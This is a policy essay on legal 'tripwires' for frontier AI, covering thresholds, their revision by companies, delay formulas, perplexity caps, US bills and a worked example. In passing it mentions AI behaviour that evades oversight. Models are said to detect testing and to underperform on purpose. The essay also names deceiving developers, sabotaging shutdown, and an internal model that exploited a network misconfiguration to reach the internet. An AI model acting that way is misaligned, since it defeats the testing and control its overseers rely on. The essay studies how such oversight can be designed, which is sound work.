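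In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will now release a model whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable. He credits the company for saying so openly, which he considers better than quietly breaking its commitments later.

Anthropic's second reason is a weaker defence than its first. If a company promises to stop when it can't provide adequate safeguards, finding that it can't is the situation the promise was meant to cover. Anthropic could reply that stopping alone would leave the lead to less careful developers. That may be true, but it was foreseeable in 2023, and it means a single company is unlikely to keep to a threshold it sets for itself when competition is fierce.

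### Do companies move their own thresholds?

Critics can find considerable support in Anthropic's record of revisions. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic (2026) calls this change a "minor revision" in its update log. In February 2026 the company wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and two weeks later it published its third policy. In May it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

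OpenAI also originally promised not to release any model above "medium risk", but in 2025 it said it would consider releasing a "high risk" one with suitable safeguards (Fortune (2025)). The change was smaller than it sounds, because the original rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers OpenAI tracks, which OpenAI justified by arguing that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other policies dealt with it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and wanted OpenAI at least to keep studying persuasion.

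The companies reply that they drew the early thresholds badly because they were describing abilities that no model yet had. There is evidence for this too. Anthropic's threshold for AI research referred to doubling the rate of progress, which could mean either that AI as a whole improved twice as fast or that each researcher got twice as much done. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April 2026. The choice matters because, if a shortage of computers held up their work, researchers could become twice as productive long before progress doubled.

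Tests also go out of date. OpenAI retired the hacking tests it had used for the High level because its models had become too good for the tests to tell them apart. It also replaced two of its three tests for Critical abilities in biology. Astra would have passed as safe either way, though the change looks suspicious. On the two old tests, it scored 0 per cent against a warning level of 30 per cent, and about 11 per cent against a warning level of 90 per cent. It was also below the warning level on all four tests in the new set. OpenAI set most of these new levels after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary.

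The charge and the reply can both be right, because a company may redraw a threshold for good technical reasons and still choose the version that lets it carry on. The regulators of the 1980s also had reasons for lowering capital requirements. Timing is probably the best clue, since a change made just before a model reaches a threshold deserves more suspicion than one made years earlier. Another is whether the new text is as strict as the old. On both counts, Anthropic's change of May 2025 looks worse than OpenAI's replacement of its biology tests.

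Competition puts further pressure on the thresholds. OpenAI's framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must find that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. These limits are sensible for one company, but if every company had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards towards those of the least careful company without breaking its own rules.

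Changing a drug trial's stopping rule after seeing the results would discredit the trial, and a bank can't choose its own capital ratio. AI companies, by contrast, write their own thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. Some outside checks are beginning to appear. In an accord with the US government, six companies promised to hire auditors by 31 December. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. This is a step towards the oversight that a monitoring board provides in a drug trial, but the reviewers assess a report that Anthropic has written, whereas a monitoring board sees the patients' results directly.

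## Designing legal tripwires for AI

A legal tripwire would stop AI companies from rewriting their own thresholds, but a threshold in a law achieves little by itself.

### The parts of a tripwire

A complete tripwire has seven parts:

1. A measure, such as a test score or a type of incident.
2. A threshold on that measure.
3. A measurer who has access to the model and nothing to gain from the result.
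4. Deadlines for measuring and for acting.
5. A default action, which follows unless someone justifies an exception.
6. The legal authority to enforce the action.
7. A condition for resuming.

Recent American policy has used some of these parts without the others. The June 2026 executive order sets a threshold and names an official to apply it, but specifies no action when the threshold is crossed. The September accord lists actions that nobody can enforce. When the Commerce Department blocked Claude Fable 5, it had the power to act but had published no threshold and no condition for lifting the block, so Anthropic had to negotiate.

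Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a similar complaint about proposals that California and members of Congress published in November 2026. The proposals would allow emergency shutdowns but rely on somebody recognising an imminent catastrophe. The shutdown procedure also needs to be rehearsed, since an order is useless if the company's staff don't know how to carry it out.

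### How delay sets the threshold

A tripwire has to go off early enough for people to act before a model becomes dangerous. If an ability doubles every *d* months, and measuring it and acting on the result take *R* months, the threshold should be no higher than

*D* / 2^(*R*/*d*),

where *D* is the dangerous level. Suppose an ability doubles every six months. If measuring and acting take six months, the trigger must sit at half the dangerous level. If they take 18 months, the ability doubles three times in the meantime, and the trigger must sit at one-eighth.

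The table gives the highest safe threshold as a share of the dangerous level. The doubling times of 4.7 and 8 months are the UK AI Security Institute's two estimates for hacking tasks.

| Delay | Doubles every 4.7 months | Doubles every 6 months | Doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 86% | 89% | 92% |
| 6 months | 41% | 50% | 59% |
| 12 months | 17% | 25% | 35% |
| 18 months | 7% | 12.5% | 21% |

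The delay runs from the last test a model passed, because the model may cross the threshold the next day. With tests every three months, a month to analyse the results and two months to issue and carry out an order, the delay is six months. Monthly tests would cut it to four, so the threshold could rise from 50 to 63 per cent of the dangerous level even if analysis and enforcement took just as long.

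Regulators should set tripwires using the fastest doubling time they find plausible. Suppose they assume six months and the true figure is 4.7. A model would be 21 per cent above the dangerous level if they took six months to stop it after it crossed the tripwire, and 78 per cent above if they took 18 months.

The formula also assumes steady growth, but success rates on the institute's Zero Energy network jumped without warning. Testers can reduce this problem by scoring each step of an attack separately, which should reveal partial ability before a model can complete the whole attack.

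A tripwire with a low threshold can stop models that are still harmless. If set at one-eighth of the dangerous level, it would stop models that are still 18 months from being dangerous. A slow regulator therefore has to choose between halting harmless models and halting dangerous ones too late. A fast regulator can let companies go much further before it intervenes.

### What to measure

| Measure | How early it warns | How a company could game it | False alarms |
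|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Use more efficient methods or copy a stronger model's answers | Many |
| Capability tests | During training or before release | Train on the test, or train the model to do badly | Some |
| Incidents | After something goes wrong | Avoid looking, or fail to report | Few |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Possibly before a burst of progress | Redefine who did the work | Probably many |
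| Perplexity | After the first stage of training | Worsen the score without weakening the model | Probably many |

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, gives the earliest warning because a company has to plan it. The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. The official who administers the law could raise this threshold but not lower it. Raising it would spare harmless models as large training runs become common. But as training methods became more efficient, equally capable models would need less compute and could fall outside the law. Compute is better suited to deciding which models to test than which to stop.

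Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. Testers need to keep the tasks secret and replace them often, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

If the law counts only incidents that cause harm, the warning comes late. Under the FRONTIER text, a "critical safety incident" can be theft of a model's weights, loss of control, a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, or actual catastrophic harm. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of these four types require no harm. Another bill from July 2026 would count attempts to sabotage a shutdown, along with unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. A trigger should depend on how serious an incident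 is rather than how many incidents a company reports, because a company that looks harder will find more.

The share of AI research done by AI could help warn of a sudden acceleration. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its computing power. But the measure is hard to define. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether it would count as self-improvement if a coding agent improved a training pipeline, or if it ran experiments and chose the best results.

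The share of research work done by AI also becomes misleading as it nears 100 per cent. Suppose AI does its part instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research would take a tenth as long with AI doing 90 per cent of the work, and a hundredth as long at 99 per cent, so a rise of nine percentage points would make it ten times faster. Real research would speed up less, because experiments still need computers and time. A rule that a person must approve each training run would be easier to check than a percentage.

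Two proposals would at least collect the data. According to the office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track the extent to which AI systems develop their successors. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

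### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A perplexity of 2 means the model's prediction of the next fragment of text is as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and not cross a limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

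Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called on 30 November for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they said developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman added that the limits could rise as human abilities and confidence in safety measures grew, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

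Downes's commentary *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) calls a limit that rises only after a company has proved its safeguards a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because such a limit includes a condition for resuming, which most tripwires lack. But The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks, so each company would decide for itself whether it had met the condition.

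Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. First, loss misses much of what makes models capable. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index Kaplan uses. Second, companies can easily game the measure. Third, a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Kaplan thinks relying on it more heavily could be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so one company's 0.8 is not comparable with another's.

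Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives an extreme example of gaming. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter.

Ivanov also estimated how much a cap would slow progress, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. On these figures, progress under a cap would continue at about 52 per cent of its former speed, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. Companies would probably progress faster than that, since they would move money and staff into whatever the cap didn't restrict. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies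 to closed models.

Even a halving would be useful, because if it lengthened the doubling time for hacking tasks from 4.7 months to 9, a regulator with a six-month delay could set its threshold at 63 per cent of the dangerous level instead of 41. Perplexity also has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in pretraining efficiency. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator at METR who considers it much better than compute alone for this reason. Perplexity is probably most useful as an early sign that a model needs thorough testing.

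### State laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the main American laws on frontier models. All three require safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Only Illinois requires third-party audits (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

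These laws produce evidence but seldom require a company to stop. The company writes its own framework, chooses the thresholds in it and reports what happens. A state can hold the company to its published promises, but a report of a dangerous ability generally does not block a release. The laws also define catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident, so thousands of small AI-assisted frauds would not count, however much they cost in total.

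AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence that later policies will need. They add that California must still ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Both arguments are reasonable for the first years of a law, but as with teenage vaping, good evidence may achieve little if no finding requires anyone to act.

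California may go further by taking the choice of threshold away from the companies. The recommendations it published on 18 November 2026 include baseline safety standards set by the state.

### Three bills in Congress

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, might have overridden all three state laws, according to DLA Piper. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three leading federal bills in December would override stronger state laws. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

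| | State laws | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard | The company | The company, within minimum requirements for its framework | The government, through licences | The government |
| Who tests | Mostly the company | Licensed private organisations | Private organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Default before release | The company may release | The company may release unless blocked | The company must wait for approval | The model must meet the standard |

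FRONTIER began as a bill from Obernolte in July, and Trahan has since revised it. The July text would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to hire an independent auditor every year. A developer that significantly changed its framework would have to publish a justification within 30 days. This would discourage, but not forbid, quiet changes just before a model reached a threshold.

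The bill's safety standard relies more on judgement than on a threshold. Developers must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether the benefits of a very useful model outweigh a small chance of such a disaster.

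*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the emergency orders in the July version of the bill. The Secretary of Commerce carries the burden of proof, a court can review the order, and penalties reach $10 million a day. The burden of proof and court review make arbitrary blocks less likely, but they also let a company continue by default. A company that just qualifies as "very large" under the bill, with revenue of $5 billion over three years, takes in about $4.6 million a day and could not afford to defy an order. A hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $137 million a day, so it might treat the fine as a cost of doing business. A penalty that grew with revenue would avoid this problem.

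Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the clearest default, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. But an understaffed licensing office could delay safe models for months, or approve models without examining them properly.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to limit the speed of development. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would let CAISI require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Bounds on capability growth are close to the technology speed limit economists have modelled. If a limit stretched the doubling time of a dangerous ability from 6 months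 to 12, a regulator that takes six months to respond could raise its threshold from 50 to 71 per cent of the dangerous level.

But the draft only permits CAISI to set these bounds, so it would not create a tripwire until CAISI chose the numbers. Most of its measures would also not start until 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law in June 2027, they would start in December 2028. An ability that doubled every 4.7 months would grow 14-fold in those 18 months.

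The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, which would cover part of the gap. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this authority as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Under that wording, officials would have discretion but no defined point at which they must act. Congress could write a few provisional thresholds into the law, based on existing tests, and let CAISI replace them once it had better ones.

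### False alarms and captured testers

Dangerous models are probably rare, so even a good test would raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 models a year are large enough to need testing and two of them are dangerous. A test that catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones would flag, on average, 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, so more than four in five alarms would be false.

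A second, independent test of the flagged models, with the same error rates, would leave about 1.6 dangerous models and one safe one still flagged. It would also raise the chance of missing a dangerous model from 10 to 19 per cent. A regulator could therefore impose a two-week hold after the first alarm and reserve long halts for models that fail both tests. Even Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, considers short delays to complete safety testing a reasonable compromise.

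Capture, in which a regulator or tester comes to serve the industry, is harder to prevent. Lorica compares private AI testers to the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities while taking fees from the banks that sold them. A draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers would let AI companies pay their own evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because an evaluator who finds too many problems may not get hired again. The government could instead collect the fees and assign the evaluators.

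SAFE would avoid private fees by using government evaluators, but Lorica doubts that agencies can hire enough people who understand the technology. It seems more practical for private testers to do most of the work and for CAISI to repeat a random sample of their tests.

Companies that help write a tripwire can also shape it to serve their own interests. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic says its proposals are sensible and that it has promoted them openly since June. Whatever Anthropic's motives, requiring an "imminent" risk suits reversible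 harms much better than irreversible ones, because by the time an attack with an open-weight model is imminent, nobody can recall the copies.

### Rivals abroad and open-weight models

A country that halts alone may lose its lead. A six-week halt could use up nearly half of the three-month lead that the best closed models have over the best open-weight model, which is Chinese. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) counters that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. The lead would still shrink, though by less, because Chinese developers also do their own research.

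How much this matters depends on how long a halt has to last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, takes Amodei to mean that the risks could become very small without much international coordination. Lifland thinks reducing them that far would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. Both could be right about different tripwires. A leading country can halt alone for a few weeks to repair a security flaw, but its lead probably wouldn't last until researchers know how to control superintelligence.

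Open-weight models need a tripwire before publication, because an order issued afterwards comes too late. Testers should remove the model's safeguards and train it a little further for misuse, since attackers can do the same. The FRONTIER text helps by treating the release of a model's weights as a substantial modification, which calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

A legal threshold can trigger defensive measures even though an American law can't prevent a foreign company from publishing a model. When a closed model first shows a dangerous hacking ability, defenders may have four to seven months before an open model matches it. The default action could be to give the operators of hospitals and power grids early access to the closed model and set a deadline for them to install security patches.

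### Use inside the company

A test just before release can miss dangers that arise earlier. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened while companies were testing their models, and in September an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. SAFE would require tests before a company deployed a model internally, while the July version of FRONTIER would let the company decide whether to run them, under its own framework.

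Some proposals would instead require three to nine months of public use before a company could use a model in its own research. Lorica objects that public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems. The requirement would also expose the public to the model first, which makes little sense if the model could cause irreversible harm.

Landymore reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. An ability that doubles every 4.7 months grows by only about 7 per cent in that time, so the wait helps mainly if testers use it to look for problems and can extend it when they find one.

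### A worked tripwire

The following example tripwire concerns a model's ability to take over a well-protected network with active defenders. Its numbers and dates are invented, except for the doubling time of 4.7 months.

1. The measure is the longest hacking task, in hours of expert work, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time with its safeguards off.
2. The threshold is 28 hours. Experts consider a model dangerous at 40 hours, measuring and acting take a month and a half, and the regulator cautiously assumes a doubling time of three months. The formula gives 40 / 2^(1.5/3), or about 28.
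3. CAISI tests every model above a set amount of training compute. It keeps the tasks secret, and a fee on developers pays for the work.
4. CAISI tests each model every 30 days during training and reports within 14 days. The company then has two days to act.
5. If a model crosses the threshold, the company stops training it, confines it to isolated computers and does not release it. The same happens if the company refuses access.
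6. The law obliges the Secretary of Commerce to order the halt. Defiance costs three times the company's average daily revenue for each day it continues. The company can appeal, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and any exception needs a second agency's written agreement.
7. Training resumes after skilled testers have spent 500 hours trying to get past the safeguards without success, and after a separate team has confirmed that the weights are secure.

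Suppose a model scores 27 hours on 1 March, just below the threshold, and training continues. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it reaches about 31 hours at the next test on 31 March and about 34 by the time the company stops training on 16 April. With a doubling time of three months, it would reach 38 hours by 16 April, still below the dangerous level, but with a doubling time of two months it would reach 45 hours and the tripwire would have failed.

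In May the testers get past the safeguards after 200 hours, so the halt continues while the company fixes the gap. In June nobody gets past the safeguards in a new 500-hour round of testing, which suggests that skilled attackers would need more than about 170 hours on average. The second team also confirms that the weights are secure.

Training restarts on 1 July, with tests every 15 days. CAISI judges the improved safeguards adequate for a model that can do up to 80 hours of expert work. The delay is now about one month, so the new threshold is 80 / 2^(1/3), or about 63 hours. The company may sell access to the model through its own computers, where the safeguards apply, but it may not publish the weights.
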